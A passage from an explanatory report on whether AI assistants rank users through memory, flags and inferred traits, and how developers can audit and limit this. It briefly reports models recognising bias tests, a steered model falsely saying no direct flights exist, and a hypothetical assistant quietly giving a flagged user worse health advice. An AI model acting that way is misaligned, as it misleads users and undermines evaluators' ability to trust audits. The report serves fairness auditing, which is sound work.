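However, a good purpose doesn't guarantee that the treatment is fair. Fourcade and Healy describe how one of them had her card rejected at a petrol station in a poor part of Oakland, California. The clerk suspected that the station's location was the reason, and the card worked a few minutes later in Berkeley. Preventing fraud is a good purpose, and the payment system may even have estimated the risk correctly, but the burden fell on a poor neighbourhood. A safety purpose justifies a restriction only to the extent that the restriction serves it, and only if a milder one wouldn't work.

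### Whether people can go elsewhere

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar systems. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that over 60% of the Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used the same service to screen CVs. If the service misjudges someone, that person may lose many opportunities at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes the case of Kyle Behm, who was rejected by one employer after another. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently scored him lower because of a mental health condition.

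Bommasani and colleagues propose a measure of this problem in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022):

homogenisation = share of people who get a bad outcome from every system ÷ share expected if the systems failed independently

Suppose two assistants each give poor answers to 10% of users. If their failures are independent, 1% of users (10% × 10%) will get poor answers from both. If the real figure is 4%, the homogenisation is 4 (4% ÷ 1%), so the assistants tend to fail the same people.

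Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture excludes more people overall. They imagine two firms that each hire one of three candidates. If both firms use the same ranking, there are six possible rankings, and any given candidate gets no job in two of them. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 combinations, and the candidate gets no job in 12. The chance is one third either way, because there are always two jobs for three people.

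This is a good reply about hiring, but it doesn't carry over well to assistants. A poor answer for one user doesn't free up a good answer for somebody else. Hedden and Raghavan accept that their result changes when each firm hires everyone above a fixed score, and that is closer to how assistants work. Suppose five assistants each wrongly restrict 10% of their users:

same judgement everywhere: 10% of users face restrictions on all five, and 90% on none

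independent judgements: 0.1⁵, or one user in 100,000, faces restrictions on all five, and 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, on at least one

The average number of restrictions per user is the same in both cases. Most people would probably prefer the second, because they could easily switch to another assistant. But someone planning an attack could switch just as easily, and needs only one permissive assistant. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to share what they know about dangerous users.

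Different assistants can also make the same judgement about a user without sharing any information. People use much the same vocabulary and grammar on every service, so if several models respond worse to weak English, changing assistants won't help much.

### What already connects one service to another

A system for joining records can start with just an identifier. Fourcade and Healy trace how the US government introduced the Social Security number in the 1930s to track workers' earnings. Over about 60 years, the tax authorities, the military and banks adopted it too, while the government kept insisting that it did not want a national identity system. The number became vital to credit reporting because it let credit bureaus match one person's records from many institutions.

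Several links between assistants and other organisations already exist, but they carry different things.

| Link | Status in late 2026 | What it carries | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory import | Exists | A summary of the user or past chats | The user chooses to move it |
| Signing in with ChatGPT | Exists | Name, email address and profile picture | Leaves out chats and memory |
| Lantern | Exists | Signals about child sexual exploitation | Each company investigates for itself |
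| Frontier Model Forum | Exists, with expansion planned | Information about threats and weaknesses | Concerns security and severe risks |
| Police referrals | Exist | Reports about particular users | Police decide whether to act |
| Portable personal memory | Proposed | Facts, preferences and assessments | The user would authorise access |

Memory import comes closest to moving a whole profile. Gemini users can paste in a summary from their old assistant or upload up to 5 GB of chat history, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini update makes it easy to import memories*. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* describes a similar process for Claude. Users can edit a summary before pasting it, but if they don't read it, the new assistant may treat the old one's guess as fact. Security flags that the old company keeps outside the model's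 context should not transfer.

Signing in with a ChatGPT account shares much less information. Under OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT*, partners such as Notion, GitLab and Airtable receive the user's name, email address and picture, and have to ask separately for anything more. They receive no judgement of the user. OpenAI records which applications people sign in to. The feature could help someone match records across services, as the Social Security number did, but an email address already makes that possible.

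Some companies share warnings about accounts through Lantern, a programme launched in 2023 for exchanging information about child sexual exploitation. OpenAI is one of its 35 participants. According to Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing*, companies shared about two million signals from 2023 to 2025, which contributed to action against 164,575 accounts. Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report* reports 31,504 accounts for 2025 alone. Payment companies can receive signals but not send them.

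Lantern is the clearest example of a judgement on one service affecting a person on another. It is far from a general reputation, because it deals with one very serious kind of abuse and its rules prohibit automated enforcement. Whether each company's own investigation protects innocent people depends on how closely its staff look at the evidence, and a reviewer with a long queue may be tempted to trust the signal.

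AI developers also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *Progress Update* lists subjects its members may share information about, including ways around safeguards, dangerous model capabilities and potential "threat actors", and describes plans to include other AI companies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies use the Forum to detect rivals who copy their models by collecting the models' answers. Neither source describes an exchange of records about ordinary users. Sharing information to stop model copying deserves more scrutiny than sharing it to stop child abuse, because the companies are also protecting their business.

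Police referrals affect far fewer people but can have much graver consequences. OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no baseline, so it's hard to tell whether the number is rising. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who told Claude about violent ideas and now faces a felony charge. A referral reports a particular danger, which police can then investigate. Referrals would look more like social scoring if police kept a lasting list of worrying chatbot users that other agencies consulted.

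The most ambitious link between assistants is still a proposal. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a report on a March workshop, recommends a single store of personal memory that users would control and many assistants could consult. Each application would see only what it needed for a task, and the store would keep users' own statements separate from what models had inferred.

One of the workshop report's examples is a pupil, Alice, who moves between two maths platforms and takes her results with her, including 0.92 for linear equations and 0.48 for word problems. These scores would help the new platform teach her, but they would be more troubling if an employer saw them ten years later. The report acknowledges that errors could spread from one system to another. This danger is greater when every assistant consults the same data store.

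Fourcade and Healy wrote in 2017 that their all-embracing form of digital capital existed mainly "in potentia". That still seems true of assistants. The existing links carry identities, memories that users choose to move, and warnings about serious harm, but none carries a general judgement of the user.

### Six test cases

The table applies the five claims to five real practices and one hypothetical case.

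| Case | Evaluates the user? | Lasts? | Worse treatment? | Unrelated or disproportionate? | Happens elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction-quality label | Unclear | For a time | No evidence | Unclear | No evidence |
| Wealth steering | Classifies by wealth | If remembered | Sometimes | Sometimes | In several models |
| Cybersecurity flag | Yes | For a time | Yes | In part | No evidence |
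| Predicted age | Classifies by age | Until corrected | For misjudged adults | Occasionally | No evidence |
| Paid plan | No | While the user pays | For those who don't pay | No | Only with permission |
| Security flag that worsens health advice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if companies share the flag |

The interaction-quality label most resembles a social score, but the evidence that it is one is the weakest. Nobody has shown that it graded users' behaviour or led to worse answers.

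**Wealth steering** does not clearly satisfy all five claims. It appeared in most of the models that Priyanshu and colleagues tested, but that finding includes requests that left the price open, where some wealthy users would have welcomed the suggestions. The clearest harm was recommending costly flights to people who had asked for the cheapest, and some models did this far more than others. Wealth steering is also an unusual kind of ranking, since the people at the top may be the ones who overpay.

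A cybersecurity flag is a judgement about a user's conduct, but it mostly affects the kind of request that caused it, much like the proportionate safety profiling that the European Commission allows. The flag is harder to justify when it affects other requests. A short delay is minor, but in early 2026 OpenAI could give a flagged programmer a weaker model for all their work, which was a disproportionate penalty, though it came from a single company and was not a general social score.

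Predicting a user's age does not involve judging their character, and the resulting restrictions are closely related to the aim of protecting children. The problem is that adults can be mistaken for minors, which is worse for those who can't verify their age. Under the new limits, a 40-year-old hunter whom ChatGPT misclassifies as a teenager might not get practical details about his own rifle. Such errors are a good reason to improve the classifier and the appeals process, but they don't make the restrictions a form of social scoring.

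A paid plan is the easiest case to judge, because paying $20 shows only that someone was willing and able to pay it. Some partner tools let ChatGPT subscribers use their plan's allowance after they sign in and give permission. A plan can therefore bring advantages elsewhere, but it works like a voucher rather than a reputation. One can still object that poorer people get weaker models, but that is a complaint about unequal access, which the label "social scoring" would obscure.

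The hypothetical case is much more serious. Suppose a programmer spends a week studying malware for a course, and the company that runs her assistant flags her account. Two months later she asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her new blood pressure tablets. The assistant would tell a new user that the combination can raise blood pressure and harm the kidneys, and that a pharmacist should check the particular tablets. Because of the flag, it gives her only one line, telling her to see a doctor.

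The company has judged her conduct, kept the judgement and used it to give her worse help with something unrelated to malware. That should count as social scoring even if only one company does it. Hidden treatment can be almost as hard to escape as a score in a shared database. She could ask another assistant, but she never sees the answer a stranger would get, so she has no reason to.

There is no evidence that any company does this. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who break its rules may lose access or "experience other penalties". That phrase is broad, but worse medical advice would be an unusual penalty. The closest real practice is ChatGPT's planned response to warning signs of violence. If a user has written about poisoning a relative and then asks about drug doses, the earlier chat is an obvious reason for caution, but it is not a reason for caution if the same user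 asks about a rash. The rule's fairness will depend on how broadly OpenAI interprets "information that could be misused", since much ordinary medical information could be.

The programmer's position would be even worse if the company shared her flag with its competitors. A requirement like Lantern's, that each company investigate for itself, would help her only if someone reviewed her activity and recognised it as coursework.

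## How developers can detect ranking of users

An outsider would struggle to find out whether a security flag makes an assistant's health advice worse, because only the company can add or remove the flag. The company could test this by sending the same health question from a flagged account and from an unflagged copy of it. A full testing programme repeats this comparison for many user signals and checks whether the same people repeatedly get worse answers.

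### Designing the comparisons

Abeliuk and colleagues propose five principles for a counterfactual audit. The first is that requests must be equivalent. When the signal is a name or stated identity, it should be the only difference in wording between versions. Dialect changes the wording throughout, so those versions should at least ask for the same thing.

The second principle is to use signals that real users send. A language model can easily rewrite requests in a dialect, but *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that models exaggerate dialect features, so text that people wrote themselves is better. If a developer has to convert text, the paper recommends tools built from linguistic data, and treats the test results as evidence of bias against that kind of text rather than against the dialect's usual speakers.

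Third, auditors should test signals in combination, because a combination can have effects that neither signal has alone. In the Chilean name audit, GPT-4o mini wrote more complex sentences for men with high-status names than for men with low-status names (d = 0.69), but there was no significant difference among women. Its helpfulness differed by status among women but not among men. An audit that tested status without separating men from women would have obscured both results.

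The remaining principles are to test conversations of several turns, since signals about the user can accumulate, and to measure several outcomes. An assistant may refuse nobody and still hedge more with some users, as Amiri-Margavi and colleagues found. The developer should choose the outcomes before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to report only the measures that showed a gap or only those that didn't.

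Some signals also carry information that the answer should reflect. Abeliuk and colleagues give the example of a user who is "VP of Strategy at a consulting firm", a title that conveys high status but also affects which career advice is relevant. Developers can avoid most of this problem by testing with questions where status is irrelevant, such as whether two medicines interact.

### Testing memory and past conduct

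To find out what memory contributes, a developer can run each comparison twice, with the user profile and without it:

effect of memory on the gap = (group A − group B, memory on) − (group A − group B, memory off)

Suppose that with memory on, an assistant answers 90% of group A's questions correctly and 86% of group B's, and that with memory off, it answers 91% and 90%. Memory has lowered accuracy for both groups and widened the gap between them from one point to four. The one-point gap that remains with memory off comes from signals in the messages.

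Simulated users make such tests affordable, but developers need to check the simulations against real users. Wang and colleagues tried three kinds, based on random past chats, relevant past chats or a written profile. Recommendations tended to vary even more between simulated users with written profiles than between real people's accounts, so a test that relies on these profiles could overstate the effect of memory.

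A test of past conduct could use the programmer from the previous section, who studied malware and later asked about ibuprofen. The developer would create two chat histories, one about malware and one about gardening, and give each to two accounts, one with a security flag and one without. Each of the four accounts would ask one question about malware and one about ibuprofen. If a flagged account gets a worse ibuprofen answer than the unflagged account with the same history, the flag is affecting answers on an unrelated subject. A flagged gardener is unrealistic, but including one separates the effect of the flag from that of the chats.

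A model is sometimes right to use a memory about one subject when answering a question about another. In *MemoryCD* (2026), memories about electronics reduced GPT-5's average error on a task about home and kitchen products from 0.43 to 0.30, while memories about books helped much less. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of unwanted memory use, includes cases where a model should use a memory, so that it can't score well by ignoring them all. Under its grading instructions, which *Memadapter* (2026) reproduces, a model may use a memory from another subject if the memory is necessary, makes the answer materially more useful, or comes from a subject the user asked about.

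This kind of grading is best at catching irrelevant memories that appear in an answer. If a flag instead makes the assistant leave out a warning about kidney damage, a grader who sees only that answer may find nothing wrong. To catch the omission, the developer needs to compare the answer with the one the assistant gives without the flag.

Removing memories one at a time can also change what the others mean. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) describes a test profile of a man called Troy that includes the line "She began weekly therapy sessions". Earlier entries show that "she" is his girlfriend. Without them, a model might conclude that Troy is in therapy.

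### How many answers a test needs

The number of answers depends on the size of the gap the developer wants to detect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models that also works for one model answering two groups of users. With separate questions for each group, it becomes

answers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 sets the significance threshold at 5%, so a test will find a gap 5% of the time when none exists. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real gap of size d, at 80%. For d = 0.25, the formula gives about 250 answers per group. Detecting a gap half that size requires four times as many answers.

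Small differences in accuracy need far more. An answer is either right or wrong, so the spread depends on the accuracy itself, and telling 90% from 89% takes

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.11) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 15,000 answers per group

A test with 250 answers per group would usually miss a gap that small.

Asking the same questions on behalf of both groups reduces the cost, because hard questions then lower both scores together. If the two groups' scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 125 pairs are enough to detect d = 0.25. (Miller's own example puts the reduction in variance at a third, but his formula gives a half.)

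These calculations assume that the answers are independent. If a developer gets 250 answers by asking ten questions 25 times each, the test provides little evidence about other questions. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the margin of error on one reading test three times larger, equivalent to having a ninth as many questions. The same problem arises when a few invented users represent a group, as in the audit by Li and colleagues, which used five biographies for each football team's fans.

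*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains that statistically significant results from small tests tend to exaggerate the true difference, because a small test can detect a modest gap only when chance has made it look larger. A developer who finds an alarming gap in a small test should repeat the test with more data before deciding how serious it is.

### Many comparisons and false reassurance

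An audit of ten subject areas, four pairs of groups and five outcomes involves 200 comparisons. If the assistant treated everyone identically, about ten would still be significant at the 5% level. The Benjamini–Hochberg method deals with this by ranking the p-values (the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference) from smallest to largest. It then finds the last one that satisfies

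p-value ≤ (rank ÷ number of comparisons) × 5%

and accepts that result and all those ranked above it. Among 200 comparisons, the twentieth smallest p-value would have to be 0.005 or less. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted gaps should then be false alarms.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, applied this correction after sending 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models assessed job applicants, borrowers and patients who differed only by name. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after the correction. The study tested how models judge third parties rather than users, but its methods apply well to users too.

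The most useful of these is a check on whether the audit could have found a gap. The researchers added artificial disparities to some rankings. They measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. A developer could do the same by deleting a warning from 10% of the answers to one group. If the test misses the deletion, its failure to find other gaps is very weak evidence that there are none.

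Vohra and Ravikiran also report the largest gap their data could not rule out. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid, but in lending and medical triage they could not. "No significant difference" was therefore stronger evidence against a penalty of that size in hiring than in the other two areas.

Models can also recognise a test. When asked about the request, the models described it as a test for bias 89% of the time if the candidates had identical applications and different names, but 2% of the time if the applications varied in quality. Developers can avoid the most obvious sign of a test by giving each invented user a separate conversation, since an assistant doesn't normally see two users side by side.

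To tell whether the remaining gaps form a ranking, the developer has to check how often the same group is behind. If the direction of each gap were random, one of two groups would trail in at least nine of ten subject areas only about 2% of the time. Real subject areas aren't fully independent, so this is a rough guide, but it distinguishes a consistent ordering from unrelated biases.

### Bias in the model that grades the answers

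The model that judges the answers may itself have the bias developers are looking for. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two texts, and gave the writers invented labels such as "educated" and "uneducated". Swapping the labels changed some choices. The models tended to prefer writers labeled "educated", but they rarely mentioned the labels in their explanations. Reading a judge's explanations is therefore a poor way to check it for bias.

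Hiding the user's identity from the judge helps, as OpenAI found in its study of names. But the judge then can't tell whether a simpler answer was well tailored or condescending. Showing it the user's history doesn't solve this problem. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested five models on 403 scenarios and found them unreliable at judging how an answer should have used the history. The models often noticed that something was wrong, but when an answer had used the history too little, they tended to say it had used it too much. They did much better when comparing two answers.

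A sensible method is to grade answers twice. First, a judge that is not told who the user is compares pairs of answers for accuracy and missing information. It grades each pair in both orders, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. People who can see the user's history then review a sample and decide whether the differences help meet the user's request. The sample should include every group of users, because the judge's grades may match people's for one group but not for another. Abeliuk and colleagues had people check 198 answers, but all the answers came from one model, and four of the five reviewers had co-written the paper.

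### Reading a model's picture of the user

Developers can also examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute as it reads a conversation. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as the user's age, from those numbers.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on a version of Llama 2 to estimate users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They lacked real conversations labelled with these traits, so they had language models play the users. The best probes were 94% to 98% accurate. The researchers then built a dashboard that displayed the estimates beside the chat and let users change them. The 19 people who tried it, mostly students and researchers, generally liked seeing the estimates and felt more in control.

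To change an estimate, the software altered the model's activations:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction associated with the trait

When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights. This is more troubling than recommending a cheaper flight, because the user would not know that a better option existed.

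The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on short word sequences from the same conversations, with no access to the model's activations, and it was 92% to 98% accurate. The role-played users had written their traits into the text so plainly that reading the activations added little or nothing. Garg recommends reporting how much of the available room for improvement a probe uses:

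share recovered = (probe score − text-only score) ÷ (best possible score − text-only score)

If a text-only classifier scores 95%, a probe scores 96% and a perfect score is possible, the probe achieves only 20% of the possible improvement over the classifier. Garg concludes that the probe accuracies neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its users' traits. The Hawaii result is separate evidence because it came from changing the activations.

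Later work shows that the accuracy of probes depends heavily on the signal. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Neplenbroek and colleagues found that probes reached 100% accuracy on conversations in which users had introduced themselves, but on real conversations they generally beat simple guessing only in some of the later layers. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports over 96% accuracy for features of writing style but only about 72% for the gender of the name at the end of a message, compared with 50% for guessing.

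Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, studied what a model assumes about the user rather than who the user actually is. They inferred these assumptions from the model's answers to follow-up requests. For example, a model that suggests a driving licence office in Tokyo apparently assumes that the user lives in Japan. They then trained a second model to detect such assumptions from the first model's activations. On real conversations with a small Llama model, its predictions matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time and the gender Llama had assumed 73% of the time. The 73% figure matters more for detecting ranking, because a wrong assumption about a user can affect the answers they get as much as a correct one.

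*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic method that translates activations into ordinary text. The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The translations suggested that the model had inferred from flimsy evidence that the user's first language was Russian. The team then found faulty training examples that paired questions translated into English with untranslated answers. The method's translations often contain false details, so the researchers look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means.

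### Why an internal trait may not affect the answer

A probe can predict a user's trait accurately even if the model doesn't use that trait. The probe may be picking up particular words that tend to go with the trait, a problem that *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes for grammatical categories. Or the model may represent the trait but not use it, as seemed to be the case with Gemini and users' apparent wealth in the blogger's salary test.

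Changing the activations is a better test, but a large enough change can produce behaviour that never occurs in normal use. Chen and colleagues also chose questions whose answers might depend on the trait, so their success rates of 93% to 100% don't show how often the trait affects answers in ordinary chats.

Developers would do better to start with an existing gap in the quality of answers. If less educated users get worse medical advice, developers can suppress the model's representation of the user's education and ask the same questions again. If the gap shrinks, and suppressing an unrelated feature doesn't shrink it, the representation was probably part of the cause. If the gap doesn't change, less educated users are still getting worse advice, but the model may be responding directly to their wording.

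### Error rates of account flags

Account flags need their own monitoring, because a low overall error rate can hide a high one for a small group. Abeliuk and colleagues cite a 2018 audit by Buolamwini and Gebru, which showed that such differences had gone unnoticed because earlier evaluators ignored who the systems were classifying. The basic measure is each group's false positive rate, which is the share of its innocent members who are flagged.

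To estimate what share of each group's flags are mistaken, reviewers have to examine a random sample of flags, ideally without knowing each user's group. They should also check some unflagged accounts, since a detector could flag few users in one group because it misses that group's real offenders.

Successful appeals are easier to count but can be misleading. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of native English speakers and 2% of non-native speakers. If half of the wrongly flagged native speakers appeal successfully, but only a quarter of the wrongly flagged non-native speakers do, successful appeals will equal 0.5% of users in both groups. The company would see no difference between the groups, although the detector wrongly flags non-native speakers twice as often.

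By the same formula as before, telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 innocent users per group, and telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500. Companies with millions of users can reach these numbers for large groups, but may have to combine several months of data for small ones.

### Groups that nobody has recorded

These rates are hard to calculate if the company doesn't know which users belong to which group. It could infer this from their writing. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found that fairly simple models can infer sensitive traits from Reddit comments. But if the company labelled all its users by race or class to check for ranking, it would create the information needed to rank them that way.

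The inferred labels would also hide part of the problem. With two groups of equal size and errors that are unrelated to how people are treated:

measured gap = (2 × accuracy − 1) × true gap

If a classifier is 61% accurate and its errors are random, the measured gap is only 22% of the true one, and detecting it takes about 20 times as many users. In practice the errors won't be random, because people who write in a stereotypical way are the easiest to classify. An assistant may treat those people differently from the rest of their group.

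Asking volunteers to state their own group is better. The company can keep their answers apart from their accounts and delete them after the analysis. Abeliuk and colleagues note that even this raises concerns about consent and re-identification, since chats can reveal who wrote them. Counterfactual audits avoid the problem by using invented users, so a developer should learn as much as possible from those first and collect personal data mainly to find out what the audits can't show, such as which real users are flagged.

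### Outside audits with donated data

A company that tests its own assistant has an incentive to find little evidence of ranking. Outsiders can overcome some of the company's secrecy by asking users to help. Wang and colleagues had 800 people paste questions into their own accounts, with 400 using each assistant. The participants were evenly divided among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. If each person answered one question, 200 Black and 200 White users of an assistant would be enough to detect a gap of about 0.28 standard deviations (d = 0.28). The researchers limited the survey to 13 questions because people dropped out of longer ones.

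Volunteers can also donate their chat histories, as 80 people did for Dash and colleagues. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), another study that used donated chats, lists the drawbacks: donors may use AI more than most people, they can leave out chats they don't want to share, and the samples tend to be small. WildChat, a large public collection, has far more conversations but no demographic information.

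An outsider could improve on both methods by having volunteers ask their assistant the same question twice, once with memory on and once with it off. This would come close to the developer's own paired test, though flags and other account signals would be present both times. To study those, auditors need the company's cooperation. Wang and colleagues ask companies to explain how personalisation works and to give researchers anonymised user profiles, or synthetic ones that resemble the real mix of users. To test a security flag, an auditor would also need test accounts on which the company could switch the flag on and off.

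## How developers can constrain ranking of users

If tests show that remembering a user's debt or an old security flag makes unrelated answers worse, a developer can keep that information out of the context or train the model to disregard it. The developer can also limit the scope and duration of any restrictions it has imposed itself. Most experiments on these remedies date from 2026, and most of the remedies make the assistant somewhat less useful.

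### Choosing which memories reach a task

The most direct remedy is to withhold memories that a task doesn't need. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter in which a second language model reads each retrieved memory alongside the current task and passes on sensitive information only if the task clearly needs it. Withheld memories stay in storage for other tasks. The paper tests the filter on 729 tasks in which an assistant wrote a message to someone else, using stored facts labelled as suitable or unsuitable to share.

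*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* compares two simpler methods on seven models. One sorts the memories under headings such as health, finance and employment but still shows the model all of them. The other scores how close each memory is in meaning to the request and discards those that score too low.

| Method | Misuse of memories | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter by need | Tasks that revealed a private fact fell from 57.6% to 31.8% | Helpful answers fell from 74.9% to 70.1% |
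| Headings by subject | Cases affected by an unrelated memory fell from 56.2% to about 47% | Failures to use a helpful memory fell from 23.3% to 20.7% |
| Strict similarity score | Cases affected by an unrelated memory fell from 56.2% to 24.4% | Failures to use a helpful memory rose from 23.3% to 71.3% |

The similarity score works badly because similar meaning is a poor test of relevance. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) points out that a memory can be similar to a request and still be inappropriate to use. For example, "Money is tight this month" resembles a question about air fares, while a nut allergy has little in common with "plan a dinner for six" but matters much more.

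Headings add almost no overhead, but nearly half the cases still fail with them. The test also used at most about 16 memories per request, while a real profile may hold hundreds. Filtering by need offers the best balance. It raised the share of answers that were both helpful and free of leaks from 30.9% to 46.0%. An assistant with no memory scored 33.2%, so unfiltered memory was slightly worse than none on this measure.

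A leak in this test means telling a private fact to an outsider. The result shows that a filter can keep facts out of a task, but it doesn't show that a filter would close a gap in answer quality between users.

Another approach is to have the model reason about whether a stored preference is relevant to the request before using it. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* and fixed 80% of the bad cases they had observed in a large commercial assistant. Because those cases were known failures, the figure doesn't show how often the model would ignore a preference the user wanted applied.

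### Memory kept within a project

A developer can also let users separate their memories. OpenAI offers project-only memory, in which chats in a project can refer to one another but not to anything outside it, and outside chats can't refer to the project. Someone could discuss their debts in one project without affecting the salary advice they get elsewhere. ChatGPT also has temporary chats, which create no memories. Before starting one, users can choose whether it may use existing memories.

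Keeping each project's memory separate requires users to plan ahead and repeat facts that matter everywhere, such as an allergy. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) describes disabled people who already separate their conversations by hand, using different accounts or personas. They accepted an assistant reusing something they had disclosed if it was relevant to the task, and more readily if the assistant said where the information came from. Separating memory by project doesn't take relevance into account, so it will sometimes block a memory that the user would have welcomed.

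Projects also do nothing about message signals. A user's dialect and spelling are the same in every project.

### Hiding a trait when proxies remain

In the study by Priyanshu and colleagues, hiding other attributes barely reduced the price gap when the agent could still see the user's finances. Hiding finances is also less effective when other information indicates wealth. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that removing a protected trait from the data is ineffective when other features encode it. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) distinguishes simple proxies, where one feature is linked to the trait, from complex proxies, where several features together are linked to it.

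Suppose an agent recommends flights costing $100 more to anyone it takes to be wealthy. The developer hides income, so the agent guesses from the user's job. If 80% of wealthy users and 20% of poor users have jobs that suggest wealth, the remaining gap is

0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $100 = $60

Suppose the agent also sees the user's neighbourhood and shopping habits, that each is as informative as the job, and that the three clues are related only through wealth. If the agent goes by the majority of the clues, it will judge 89.6% of wealthy users and 10.4% of poor users to be wealthy, and the gap will be about $79. Hiding the job as well would reduce the gap less than the developer might hope.

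### Limits on access and limits on use

Some tasks require information that could lead an assistant to rank users. An agent that pays bills has to see the user's bank balance, so the developer can't hide it and instead wants to limit how the agent uses it. The agent may check whether a payment will clear, but the balance should not affect which flights it recommends.

A limit on access to the user's balance is easier to enforce than a limit on its use, because the developer can check directly whether the software loads the balance. To check a limit on use, the developer has to change the balance and see whether the recommendations change. Developers can sometimes replace a limit on use with a limit on access by having one process choose flights without seeing the account and another pay for the flight the user picks. Users can also limit use themselves by naming a maximum price, which nearly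 eliminated the gap for most capable models in the flight study.

Stanford HAI's workshop report proposes limiting access to a shared memory store. An application would receive only the context needed for a defined task, purpose and duration. Users could withdraw permission at any time, and a permanent log would record which data each agent had read. The log would show that a shopping agent had opened a tax return, but not whether the tax return had changed the agent's recommendation.

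### What a profile should keep, and for how long

Developers can also reduce the damage a profile can do by storing less in it. Goel and colleagues tested retention rules such as "Do not retain the user's health information", which a language model enforced by screening each fact before storage. Without enforcement, their memory system could recall up to 100% of the facts that users had banned, compared with at most 15.6% with enforcement. However, enforcement also made the system drop 15.5% of the facts that users had allowed.

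Developers could start by excluding health information, because *PersistBench* found that medical memories spilled into unrelated tasks more than any other kind. Financial memories did so somewhat less. Group labels are also good candidates for exclusion. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) reports that giving models a demographic profile made their answers to different people in a group more alike, and suggests having assistants remember what individuals have said and done instead. These exclusions would remove the most explicit signals, but a long personal history can still contain many proxies for them.

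Developers can make remembered facts expire, because a fact that was true when the user mentioned it may no longer be true. A note that money is tight this month should not affect recommendations a year later, and models can't be relied on to notice that the note is old. Goel and colleagues tested five memory systems on 400 scenarios in which a remembered fact had gone out of date. The systems passed 36% to 70% of the checks on whether the assistant recognised the change and answered accordingly.

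A sensible expiry date for a stored fact depends on the kind of fact. An allergy should stay until the user removes it, while a temporary shortage of money might lapse after a month unless the user confirms it. The software will sometimes set the wrong date and delete something useful. If a user turns off OpenAI's feature for drawing information from past chats, OpenAI schedules that information for deletion within 30 days, but this deadline follows a user's request and doesn't make old notes expire on their own.

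### Profiles that users can read and correct

Users can correct an assistant's memories only if it reports them accurately and then acts on the correction. Goel and colleagues found that when users asked what an assistant remembered about a subject, the answers scored between 66% and 84% for completeness and accuracy. When users asked an assistant in conversation to forget a fact, the best system succeeded 47% of the time, and three of the five systems never succeeded. No system carried out more than 3.7% of requests to change a fact.

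The test for changes was strict because the assistant also had to update other facts that depended on the one the user had corrected. Some systems could not act on requests in ordinary language. The figures come from research versions of these systems, so they don't show how well the buttons in a commercial app work, but they are a good reason to provide buttons.

Even with buttons, a user who wants to remove a fact from ChatGPT may have to delete a saved memory, the original chat and any file that contains it. Users may also be able to mark a source as relevant or not relevant to an answer. This comes closer than deletion to limiting how a fact is used, since the fact can stay in the account.

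Letting users correct an assistant's memories can't be the main protection against ranking, because users seldom know that a memory has made an answer worse. The memory may also be accurate. Someone who is short of money has nothing to correct, but still shouldn't get worse medical advice.

### Instructions and warning labels

The simplest remedy for information that does reach the model is an instruction to ignore it. Ma and colleagues tested this on the agents whose memories they had filled with prejudiced remarks. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and one memory system, the spread between groups grew by 2.31 points over 80 exchanges without the instruction, and by 2.21 points with a standing instruction to stay neutral. They found that general warnings often made the model overcompensate in favour of marginalised groups, which also widens the spread.

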